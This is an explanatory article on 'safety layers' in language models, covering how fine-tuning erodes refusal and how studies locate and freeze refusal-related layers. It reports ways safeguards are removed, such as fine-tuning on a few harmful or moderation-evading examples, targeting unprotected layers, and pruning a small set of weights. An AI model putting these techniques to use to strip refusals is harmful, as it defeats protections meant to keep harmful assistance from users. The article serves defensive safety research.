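# Safety layers in language models: locating them and protecting them during fine-tuning

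## How fine-tuning weakens refusal, and why researchers look at layers

Pretraining a large language model on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers, and often on human preferences between answers, to produce an *aligned model* that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many users train the aligned model further on their own data, for example to make it better at medical questions or at a company's style of writing. This later stage, called *fine-tuning*, often weakens the model's refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. That loss is called *safety erosion*.

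Some researchers try to keep fine-tuning from weakening refusal by finding the part of the network that refusal depends on and protecting it. This part is usually a run of adjacent layers, called the *safety layers*. Different methods identify different runs, so the term is unclear unless the method is named.

### Layers, the residual stream and the last token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that recurs throughout this literature, has 32 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then processes the vector at each token separately. Both parts compute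 something to add to the vector and leave the rest of it alone. Apart from some rescaling,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention and m(ℓ) the output of its feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and its value at one token after one layer a *hidden state*. Because the layers share one sum, a change in an early layer alters the input of every layer above it.

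Layer numbers increase from the input upward, starting at 0 in some papers and 1 in others, so a reported position can differ by one. A band [i, j] contains layers i through j, inclusive.

Most studies of refusal examine the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first token of its answer there. In a chat model's input, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's, so "the last token" can mean the last token of the request or the last token of the template. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured hidden states at both positions and got very different results.

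### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and freezing

A model's weights are the numbers in the matrices that attention and the feed-forward networks use to multiply their inputs. Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with a desired answer, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. This objective covers refusal only if the data contain refusals. *Full fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model.

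*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that trains far fewer parameters and that many studies of safety erosion use. The original weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. Fine-tuning adjusts only two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The layer then uses W + BA as its weights.

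For example, let W be the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which returns any input unchanged, and let r = 1, with B the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). The product BA is a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, −0.4). For the input (1, 1, 1), W gives (1, 1, 1), BA gives (−0.1, 0, −0.2), and the adapted layer outputs their sum, (0.9, 1, 0.8). Because BA has rank one, it can change the output only along the direction (1, 0, 2), whatever the input. Training six numbers instead of nine is a small reduction, but in GPT-3, where the vectors have 12,288 entries, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers and a rank-2 update only 49,152. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

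*Freezing* means leaving chosen parameters unchanged during fine-tuning. LoRA always freezes a layer's original weights W, but the layer's behavior still changes because LoRA adds the trained update BA. Freezing a layer under LoRA therefore means attaching no update to it, while under full fine-tuning it means keeping the layer's weights fixed. Researchers froze layers before they used the practice for safety. Hu and colleagues list training some layers and freezing others as a simple variant of ordinary fine-tuning, and cite a GPT-2 baseline that adapts only the last two layers. A frozen layer's outputs can still change if layers below it are trained, because its input changes. Only a frozen band that starts at the first layer is guaranteed to produce the same hidden states as before.

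### How much refusal a model loses

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made safety erosion a research topic with their findings in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the *harmfulness rate* is the share of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly, in the last two rows below, are ordinary collections of instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful.

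| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's request. Each harmful example weakened refusal far more than each harmless one, and the effect extended to test instructions that did not overlap with the training data. However, most people who fine-tune a model use harmless datasets.

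Both of those models are old now, but fine-tuning also weakens refusal in newer ones. Cao and colleagues made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and 84 of them raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by at least 10 percentage points. That proportion reflects the choice of datasets more than the effect of fine-tuning in general, since instruction-style data (Alpaca, Dolly and a coding counterpart, Code-Alpaca) account for 81 of the 84 cases. Data for a narrow task, such as the GSM8K collection of school mathematics problems or the MedQA medical questions, mostly changed compliance by a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning raised compliance more than LoRA did on the same data. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at the start, between 34% and 59% after LoRA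 on the instruction-style sets, and between 54% and 84% after full fine-tuning on them. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as many as 26.

It is still unclear why some harmless data weaken refusal and other harmless data do not. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, proposes that refusal weakens more when the fine-tuning data resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. The experiments compared models aligned from a Llama-2 base, using safety data that varied in similarity to the later task. Low similarity reduced the harmfulness score after fine-tuning by up to 10.33%, which leaves much of the weakening unexplained.

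Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the version of each that performed best on its task. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful responses rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%, in line with the small effects that Cao and colleagues found for this dataset. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had started out much less safe, the share fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The result could also depend on the test, as Llama-3.1-8B after GSM8K looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Preserving refusal on one model, one dataset and one test is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works.

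### Who is fine-tuning, and why

The same loss of refusal can come about in three situations, and a defense that is adequate in one may be useless in another.

A well-meaning user may fine-tune a model on harmless data and want it to keep its refusals. Such a user will accept any protection that does not hurt performance on the task. Cao et al. and Vishnubhotla et al. study this case in their experiments.

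A company that offers fine-tuning as a service may receive a customer's dataset that accidentally includes some harmful examples. The harmful share is probably small, and it does not depend on how the provider protects the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this accidental contamination separately from attacks in which the attacker sets the harmful fraction.

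A customer who intends to remove refusal poses a different problem because they can adapt to the defense. They can add more harmful examples and, if they know which layers the provider has protected, target the others. Screening the training data will not reliably reveal their intent. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained no toxic content and that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged, and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%. Someone who has downloaded an open model is even harder to stop, because freezing and constraining both require the person running the training to want the protection, and here that person is the attacker.

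### What the studies measure

The evidence on safety layers comes in several units, and papers often use similar names for different ones.

- The *harmful rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model is willing to answer. The "harmful compliance" of Cao and colleagues is a measure of this type, with another language model judging whether each answer complies. The harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues is stricter, since it counts only answers with the worst score.
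- The *explicit refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that meet with a recognizable refusal. Lee and colleagues check each reply against a list of refusal patterns and also require it to be coherent, so that gibberish containing an apology does not count.
- A *guard model* is a separate language model trained to classify content. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, takes a request and a reply and labels them safe or unsafe. A reply can be safe without refusing, for instance when it discusses the dangers of what the user asked for and gives no usable help, and the guard's label and explicit refusal disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Guard models also fail on odd text. After training on multiple-choice questions, one of the Qwen models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled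 many of these letters unsafe.
- *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 such prompts beside 200 that are really unsafe. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would look perfect.
- *Task accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the task that the fine-tuning was for. A method can keep refusal intact simply by preventing the model from learning, and only task accuracy exposes that.

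### From a weakened refusal to particular layers

The obvious remedy is to change the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The model's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning, 31.8% after fine-tuning without the added refusals, and 19.7% at best with them. Because the refusals only partly offset the increase, it made sense to ask what fine-tuning changes inside the network.

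Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with it. Three years later, Cao and colleagues tested one version of the forgetting idea with *probes*, linear classifiers that use hidden states to separate harmful from harmless requests. They fitted the probes on each aligned model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, and to 87% in those whose refusal had held. Some of that shrinkage is unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length also worked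 less well at this token, though its decline tracked the loss of refusal much less closely. The information that a request is harmful therefore survives fine-tuning, but the model seems to fail to convert it into a refusal.

In these models, the fine-tunes that weakened refusal diverged from the others somewhere between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. This is suggestive, but a probe shows only what information a hidden state contains, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change they measured causes the loss of refusal.

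Other work had already tied refusal to particular places in aligned models. Lee and colleagues list a single direction in the residual stream, a contiguous set of middle layers and the first few tokens of the answer, and observe that each finding suggests protecting that place as a defense. Layers are convenient to protect because each has its own weights, so whoever runs the training can treat layers differently without changing the data. But showing that refusal depends on certain layers doesn't establish that protecting them preserves refusal, which needs separate evidence.

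The proposed remedies freeze, constrain or restore chosen layers. Freezing keeps the layers' weights fixed while the rest of the model trains, as in Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Constraining lets the layers learn but limits the size or direction of their updates. Restoring follows ordinary fine-tuning and moves the layers' weights partly or fully back to their values in the aligned model.

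## What it means for a layer to be critical for safety

Freezing, constraining and restoring layers all depend on having found the ones that are critical for safety. "Critical for safety" can mean at least four things, and papers often shift from one meaning to another. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, for example, each step tests a different claim. Li and colleagues define safety layers as the ones crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones, locate them partly by scaling weights and observing how refusals change, and then freeze them in the hope of preserving refusal.

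| Name used here | Claim about the layer | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Its hidden states differ between harmful and harmless prompts | Fit a probe, or compare the hidden states directly |
| Control | Changing the layer changes refusal | Remove, scale or edit the layer and count refusals |
| Restoration | Supplying the layer's healthy state brings refusal back | Copy hidden states or weights from the aligned model into one that does not refuse |
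| Protection | Keeping the layer unchanged during fine-tuning preserves refusal | Freeze the layer, fine-tune the rest and count refusals |

Someone who wants to defend a model needs the last property in the table, protection. The other three are easier to test, but none of them guarantees the one below it.

### From decodability to control

A model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without using it to refuse. Lee and colleagues fitted probes on three base models that had no safety training and on their aligned versions. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The base models reached 0.907 to 0.944, and the aligned models reached 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84. Most of what a probe detects therefore comes from pretraining,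 and much of it reflects vocabulary.

Refusal in an aligned model does not necessarily depend on the parts where probes work best. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) in Llama-2-7B-chat. More than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, so the probes barely narrowed the search. For the same loss of general ability, removing individual weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers weakened refusal more than removing the best-scoring heads did. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way took the model from refusing all the test requests to answering nearly all of them, while its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above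 50%, compared with 58% before.

The general tasks are essential to that experiment. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, whether or not ordinary answers also needed them, refusal disappeared again, but accuracy on those tasks fell to about 35%. A model that can no longer write sensible text can't write a sensible refusal either, so we can learn little about safety in particular from this kind of damage.

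Controlling a behavior by editing one part of a model is also weak evidence that the behavior is located there, unless the experimenter tries other locations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Previous work had used probes to choose 16 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random heads and saw much less improvement. But when they replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to be as effective as possible, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. When they edited single heads drawn at random, five of the 24 they tried were each enough on their own, and none of the five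 had scored well on the probes. Refusal may not behave exactly like truthfulness, but a successful edit in one layer does not rule out equally successful edits in many others.

### From control to restoration

Damaging a layer and restoring it test different things. If refusal depends on several layers, damaging one of them may stop the model from refusing, but restoring only that layer will not bring refusal back when the others are also damaged.

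One way researchers supply the healthy state is *activation patching*. They run the aligned model and the damaged model on the same text, replace the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the aligned model's, and let the remaining layers compute the answer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a successful patch after layer ℓ reflects the combined effect of all layers from the first to ℓ, and layer ℓ itself may have contributed nothing. For the same reason, patching the full state at the last layer always succeeds.

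The other way is to copy weights, which does isolate particular layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had the safety training. They copied parts of the aligned model into the other and tested the hybrids on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, all chosen because the aligned model refused them and its counterpart complied. The table totals the three sets, so a hybrid that refused every prompt would score 90.

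| Weights copied from the aligned model | RealSafe-R1-7B pair (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B pair (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 6 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 21 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 0 |
| First half | 29 | 30 |
| Second half | 38 | 2 |
| Attention in every layer | 17 | 5 |
| Feed-forward networks in every layer | 63 | 42 |

No band of five layers restored even a quarter of the refusals, and the half of the network that helped more differed between pairs. Within the feed-forward networks, the effect was somewhat concentrated. Zong and colleagues copied these networks in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that raised refusal most, and all six searches started with layers 8–11 (counting from 0). But in five of the six, adding further aligned blocks at some point made the model refuse less. The blocks interact, so a block's score in isolation is a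 poor guide to its effect when combined with others.

### From restoration to protection

Even a clean restoration result describes a fine-tuning run that has already finished, but freezing the band changes how the run proceeds. Training must then reduce the loss by changing other layers, and those changes may remove refusal in a way that the original run did not. Lee and colleagues froze the layers that their patching had identified and found that enough harmful training data still removed refusal.

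Researchers had earlier found a similar gap when they tried to correct facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding a fact inside a network helps to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, could complete correctly.

They found the facts with *causal tracing*, which is a restoration experiment. The model first completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenters then add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, which in this example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally they run the noisy prompt again while copying in what the feed-forward networks computed in the clean run, at one token and five adjacent layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

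tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

If the copied values brought "Seattle" back to 0.462, for instance, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922, or one half.

Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They edited every fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing located the right place to intervene, edits should have worked best in the layers with large tracing effects.

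Tracing effects barely predicted edit success. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The average edit scored above 96% at every layer except the last, even though tracing located many of the facts in layers other than the one edited. Hase and colleagues also tested four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. The layer where tracing finds a fact is therefore not generally the best one to edit, and always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than following the tracing.

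Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because all layers write to the same residual stream, an edit in one can override what others have added. An editor can therefore work almost anywhere, but protecting one band of layers may not be enough to preserve refusal, since a change outside the band could override it in the same way. However, they studied short factual prompts in two small models, and a targeted edit of one fact differs from fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that protecting a layer will preserve a behavior just because restoring that layer brings the behavior back, but whether protection works for refusal remains an open question.

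### The argument for protecting layers

The case for layer protection combines several of these claims with one about learning. It needs four premises:

1. Refusal depends on an identifiable band of layers.
2. Fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing that band.
3. Leaving the band unchanged is enough to keep refusal.
4. The model can learn the new task in its other layers.

Premise 1 would be false if bands of the same size elsewhere in the model had the same effect on refusal, or if the band moved whenever researchers changed the test prompts. The transplants by Zong and colleagues partly support the premise and partly count against it. Layers 8–11 came first in every search, across two model families and three sets of prompts, which is more agreement than chance would produce. But the best transplants drew on feed-forward networks throughout the model, and no five-layer band performed nearly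 as well, although Zong and colleagues tried only three positions for such a band.

One could try to refute premise 2 by taking a model damaged by fine-tuning and restoring the band's aligned weights. If the model still complies with harmful requests that the aligned model refuses, changes outside the band are enough to weaken refusal.

Much of the available evidence is less direct than either test. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that keeps refusal-related directions in the hidden states stable, reports that ordinary fine-tuning distorts those directions most in the middle-to-late layers. Cao and colleagues found something similar at the last token of the template, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests was smallest in the last third of the layers. Both places are later than layers 8–11 of a 28- or 32-layer model, where refusal is concentrated. However,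 measurements of hidden states show only where the damage is visible, and the weights responsible could be in any layer up to that point, including layers 8–11.

A freezing experiment tests premise 3. If refusal falls with the band frozen, the premise is false for that model and that training data. Wei and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on individual weights, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. With two thirds of all the weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests after ten examples, compared with 53% when nothing was frozen. After 100 examples, freezing made little difference, with failure rates of 89% and 94%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

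In that experiment, removing a small set of safety-critical weights destroyed refusal, but freezing a far larger set did little to preserve it. So even when a small set of weights controls refusal in a model, freezing weights may not protect it. The frozen weights were scattered through the network, however, so the experiment does not show whether freezing a contiguous band would work.

Task accuracy tests premise 4. If a model with a frozen band learns the task clearly less well than an unrestricted one, the task needed those layers. This premise is in some tension with the one before it, because unfrozen layers flexible enough to learn medicine or a company's writing style can probably also learn to answer harmful requests. Layer protection works only if the training data teach those layers the task without teaching them to comply with such requests. That is plausible for data from a narrow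 harmless task, but much less so for data that contain harmful requests with compliant answers, which train the model to comply directly.

### A toy example of freezing

Freezing can also delay the loss of refusal for a reason unrelated to which layers are frozen. The following model illustrates this but is not evidence about real networks.

Let the refusal score be s = a·h + b, where h is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The parameter a is in an early layer and starts at 2, while b is in a late layer and starts at 0. The model refuses when s is above 1, so at the start it refuses harmful prompts, which score 2, and answers harmless ones, which score 0. Each step of fine-tuning lowers every trainable parameter by 0.1.

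| What fine-tuning can change | Score of a harmful prompt after t steps | Step at which refusal ends |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 − 0.2t | 5 |
| b only (a frozen) | 2 − 0.1t | 10 |
| a only (b frozen) | 2 − 0.1t | 10 |

A control experiment on the original model would single out a. Setting a to 0 ends refusal, while setting b to 0 changes nothing because b is already 0. Yet freezing either one makes refusal last five steps longer, entirely because it halves the number of values that training can change. An experimenter who compared unrestricted training only with the run in which a is frozen would see refusal last twice as long and wrongly credit the early layer.

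Whether a prompt is harmful also remains decodable. With *a* frozen, a harmful prompt scores 1 at step 10 and a harmless one scores −1. The gap is still 2, as it was at the start, but the model has stopped refusing.

Position would matter if training moved the two numbers at different speeds. Suppose each step lowers a by 0.15 and b by 0.05. Unrestricted training still ends refusal at step 5, but now freezing a delays this to step 20 and freezing b only to step 7. The run with b frozen is needed to show that the longer delay comes from freezing the early layer specifically. Such a run is a *matched control*, which applies the same intervention to equally many layers elsewhere, with the same data and the same amount of training. Even when a layer protects refusal better than the control, the protection may not be permanent. Here, freezing a only slows the erosion, so refusal still ends at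 step 20, and whether that delay is long enough depends on how long the user trains.

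## Locating safety layers by comparing prompts and scaling weights

The procedure behind SPPFT, from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, has two steps. Li, Yao and colleagues first find the layers where harmful and harmless prompts begin to produce different hidden states, which tests whether the distinction can be decoded. They then adjust the boundaries of that range by scaling the layers' weights and counting refusals, which tests whether the layers control refusal. They applied the procedure to four small chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

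### Comparing pairs of prompts

The first step uses 100 harmful questions and 100 ordinary ones. The experimenters put each question into the model's chat template and record the hidden state at the last token after every layer. That token belongs to the template, so the token and its vector before the first layer are the same for every question. Any later difference in the vector must come from the question, through attention.

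The experimenters then draw 500 random pairs of two types. A normal–normal pair contains two ordinary questions, and a normal–malicious pair contains one ordinary and one harmful question. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Taking the arccosine turns it into the angle between them, θ. The mean angle gap at layer ℓ is

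gap(ℓ) = (1/500) Σ [θ_NM,k(ℓ) − θ_NN,k(ℓ)],

where the sum runs over k = 1 to 500, θ_NM,k is the angle in the k-th normal–malicious pair and θ_NN,k the angle in the k-th normal–normal pair. If the similarities in one draw are 0.80 and 0.95, for instance, the angles are 36.9° and 18.2°, and the draw contributes 18.7°.

Angles are more sensitive than cosines when the vectors are nearly parallel, as they tend to be in the first layers. A drop in cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.98 widens the angle by 3.4°, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 widens it by only 0.7°.

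The gap stays near zero for the first few layers, then grows quickly, then levels off. The provisional band runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off.

This step reproduces well. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, a separate group (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on the same four models with nine more sets of harmful questions. Every set gave a curve of the same shape, with the bends in nearly the same places. But the group used the original ordinary questions each time, so the curve could still depend on those.

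The gap could also depend on something other than harm, because harmful test questions tend to share a vocabulary that ordinary ones lack. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words could separate AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. A model that responded only to unusual words or topics might therefore show a gap too.

### Does alignment create the gap?

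Li, Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison on the base models of Llama-3, Llama-2 and Gemma. (Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-3.) They saw no comparable gap and concluded that safety layers result from alignment.

The probes that Lee and colleagues fitted to base models seem to contradict this. They drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, so that vocabulary would be less useful for telling the two apart. The base and aligned models received identical tokens, including the chat template, so only their weights differed. The table gives the AUROC at four depths, with the base model first.

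| Depth in the network | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.915 → 0.958 | 0.907 → 0.946 | 0.931 → 0.961 |
| 45% | 0.944 → 0.972 | 0.932 → 0.970 | 0.941 → 0.969 |
| 60% | 0.936 → 0.971 | 0.944 → 0.976 | 0.943 → 0.972 |
| 75% | 0.937 → 0.965 | 0.944 → 0.976 | 0.943 → 0.969 |

Alignment raised the score everywhere, but by no more than 0.043.

Both findings can be true. Cosine similarity depends on every coordinate of a hidden state, so a difference along one direction barely changes it if the rest of the vector is large. A probe can still detect that difference because it can use that one direction and ignore everything else.

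A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Let each hidden state have 4,096 coordinates and three parts: a component of length 10 that all prompts share, a random component of length 5 that is particular to the prompt, and one coordinate that equals +δ for a harmful prompt and −δ for a harmless one. In so many dimensions two random components are almost perpendicular, so they add almost nothing to the dot product. The similarities are then

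- normal–normal: (100 + δ²) / (125 + δ²)
- normal–malicious: (100 − δ²) / (125 + δ²)

With δ = 1, the angles are 36.7° and 38.2°, a gap of 1.5° that would be hard to see on a plot. With δ = 5, they are 33.6° and 60.0°, a gap of 26.4°. Yet a probe that reads the harm coordinate classifies every prompt correctly in both cases.

On this reading, pretraining produces the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and alignment enlarges it until it makes up a substantial part of the hidden state where the answer begins. This seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has shown it directly. Lee and colleagues tested none of the base models that Li, Yao and colleagues tested, and they used different prompts. Running both measurements on one base model with the same prompts would settle the question.

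Even if alignment does enlarge the gap, safety training may not be the cause. Aligned models have also learned to hold conversations, and they prepare a reply at the last template token. A base model has had little reason to gather information about the request there. The right comparison is with a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. Suitable pairs would be those Zong and colleagues used for their weight transplants, in which only one model had the safety training.

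### Why harmless questions are the gauge

The angle gap locates the edges of the safety layers only approximately, and it doesn't show that these layers affect refusal. The second step is therefore to multiply the weights of a band of layers by a factor α and observe what the model refuses.

One way to measure the effect of scaling is to count the harmful requests that the model answers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, multiplying the weights of layers 7–12 by 1.2 cut this count from 29 to 9, so amplifying these layers evidently makes the model more cautious. But scaling layers 6–12 also reduced it to 9, so the count doesn't show whether layer 6 is one of the safety layers. Most aligned models already refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the count can't fall much.

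The refusal rate has more room to rise or fall on harmless questions that sound dangerous. An aligned model refuses some of them and answers others, so a modest change in its tendency to refuse should change its response to many of them. Li, Yao and colleagues wrote 721 such questions, like "how to kill a process". They treat over-refusal as a side effect of alignment, so strengthening the safety layers should increase it and weakening them should reduce it.

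*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this choice. The researchers trained probes on malicious and ordinary prompts in three chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a large collection of prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, the probes classified them much as they did malicious prompts. In Llama-3, translating the hidden states of such prompts into the words they favor gave a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately", whereas ordinary prompts gave agreeable words and malicious ones gave apologies. Because these prompts fall between the two groups, a small change to the model should affect how it responds to them.

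The same study also found that, beyond the early layers, the hidden states of over-refused prompts were more similar to those of malicious prompts than the hidden states of ordinary prompts were. The difference between the two groups in the first step may therefore partly reflect how dangerous a question sounds. If so, a search that maximizes over-refusal could favor layers that react to a word like "kill" over layers that detect the user's intent.

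Over-refusal and the refusal of harmful requests also don't always change together. Zhang and colleagues modified a training method that defends against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) to reduce over-refusal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of OR-Bench prompts refused fell from 74.7% to 41.7%. The success rate of attacks stayed almost the same on one test (11.7% before, 11.3% after) and rose slightly on another (6.4% to 8.2%). In Mistral-7B, the two were harder to separate. Over-refusal fell from 50.0% to 27.9%, but attack success roughly doubled on one test and tripled on the other. A change in over-refusal is therefore a reasonable sign that something related to refusal has changed, but a poor measure of how much a layer protects against harmful requests.

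### Scaling the band and moving its edges

Multiplying a layer's weights by α affects the layer by more than a factor of α, because the effects of its matrices multiply. Attention compares a query vector at one token with key vectors at others, and separate matrices produce the queries and keys. Scaling both matrices by 1.2 multiplies the resulting scores by 1.44, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Two more matrices determine what attention adds to the residual stream, and scaling them contributes another factor of 1.44. The feed-forward networks in these models multiply the outputs of two matrices and pass the result through a third, so their output grows by roughly 1.2³, or 1.73. In a scaled band of seven layers, each layer after the first also receives altered output from the layers below it.

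The scaling factor α has to stay fairly close to 1, but far enough from it to noticeably change the number of refusals. If it is too far away, the model produces broken text, and the count no longer measures caution. The factor was 1.2 for Llama-3 and 0.8 for Phi-3. A factor below 1 reverses the expected effect, so the search looks for the fewest refusals instead of the most.

For α above 1, the search runs as follows:

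1. Take the provisional lower edge i₀ from the angle gap.
2. Keep i₀ fixed and extend the band upward one layer at a time. At each size, scale the whole band by α and count the refusals R(i₀, j). The upper edge j* is the j with the highest count.
3. Keep j* fixed and move the lower edge in the same way. The final lower edge i* is the i with the highest R(i, j*).

The rule depends on the assumption that scaling an additional safety layer raises the count, while scaling an unrelated layer lowers it because safety layers then make up a smaller share of the amplified layers. If this holds, the count should peak where the safety layers end.

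*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports these bands:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | [6, 12] | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | [6, 14] | 28% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 18 | [6, 11] | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | [11, 15] | 16% |

The bands in the three 32-layer models all lie in the lower half, although the paper describes them as being in the middle of the model. Their position also varies between models of the same depth. The bands of Llama-3 and Phi-3 share only layers 11 and 12, so protecting a new model requires running the search again.

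### A three-stage account of the layers

From these results, Li, Yao and colleagues propose that an aligned model processes a prompt in three stages. The layers below the band make a preliminary pass over the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the layers above the band analyze the meaning. These stages correspond to the three parts of the angle-gap curve. The paper also supports them with maps of attention scores, in which the middle region again stands out.

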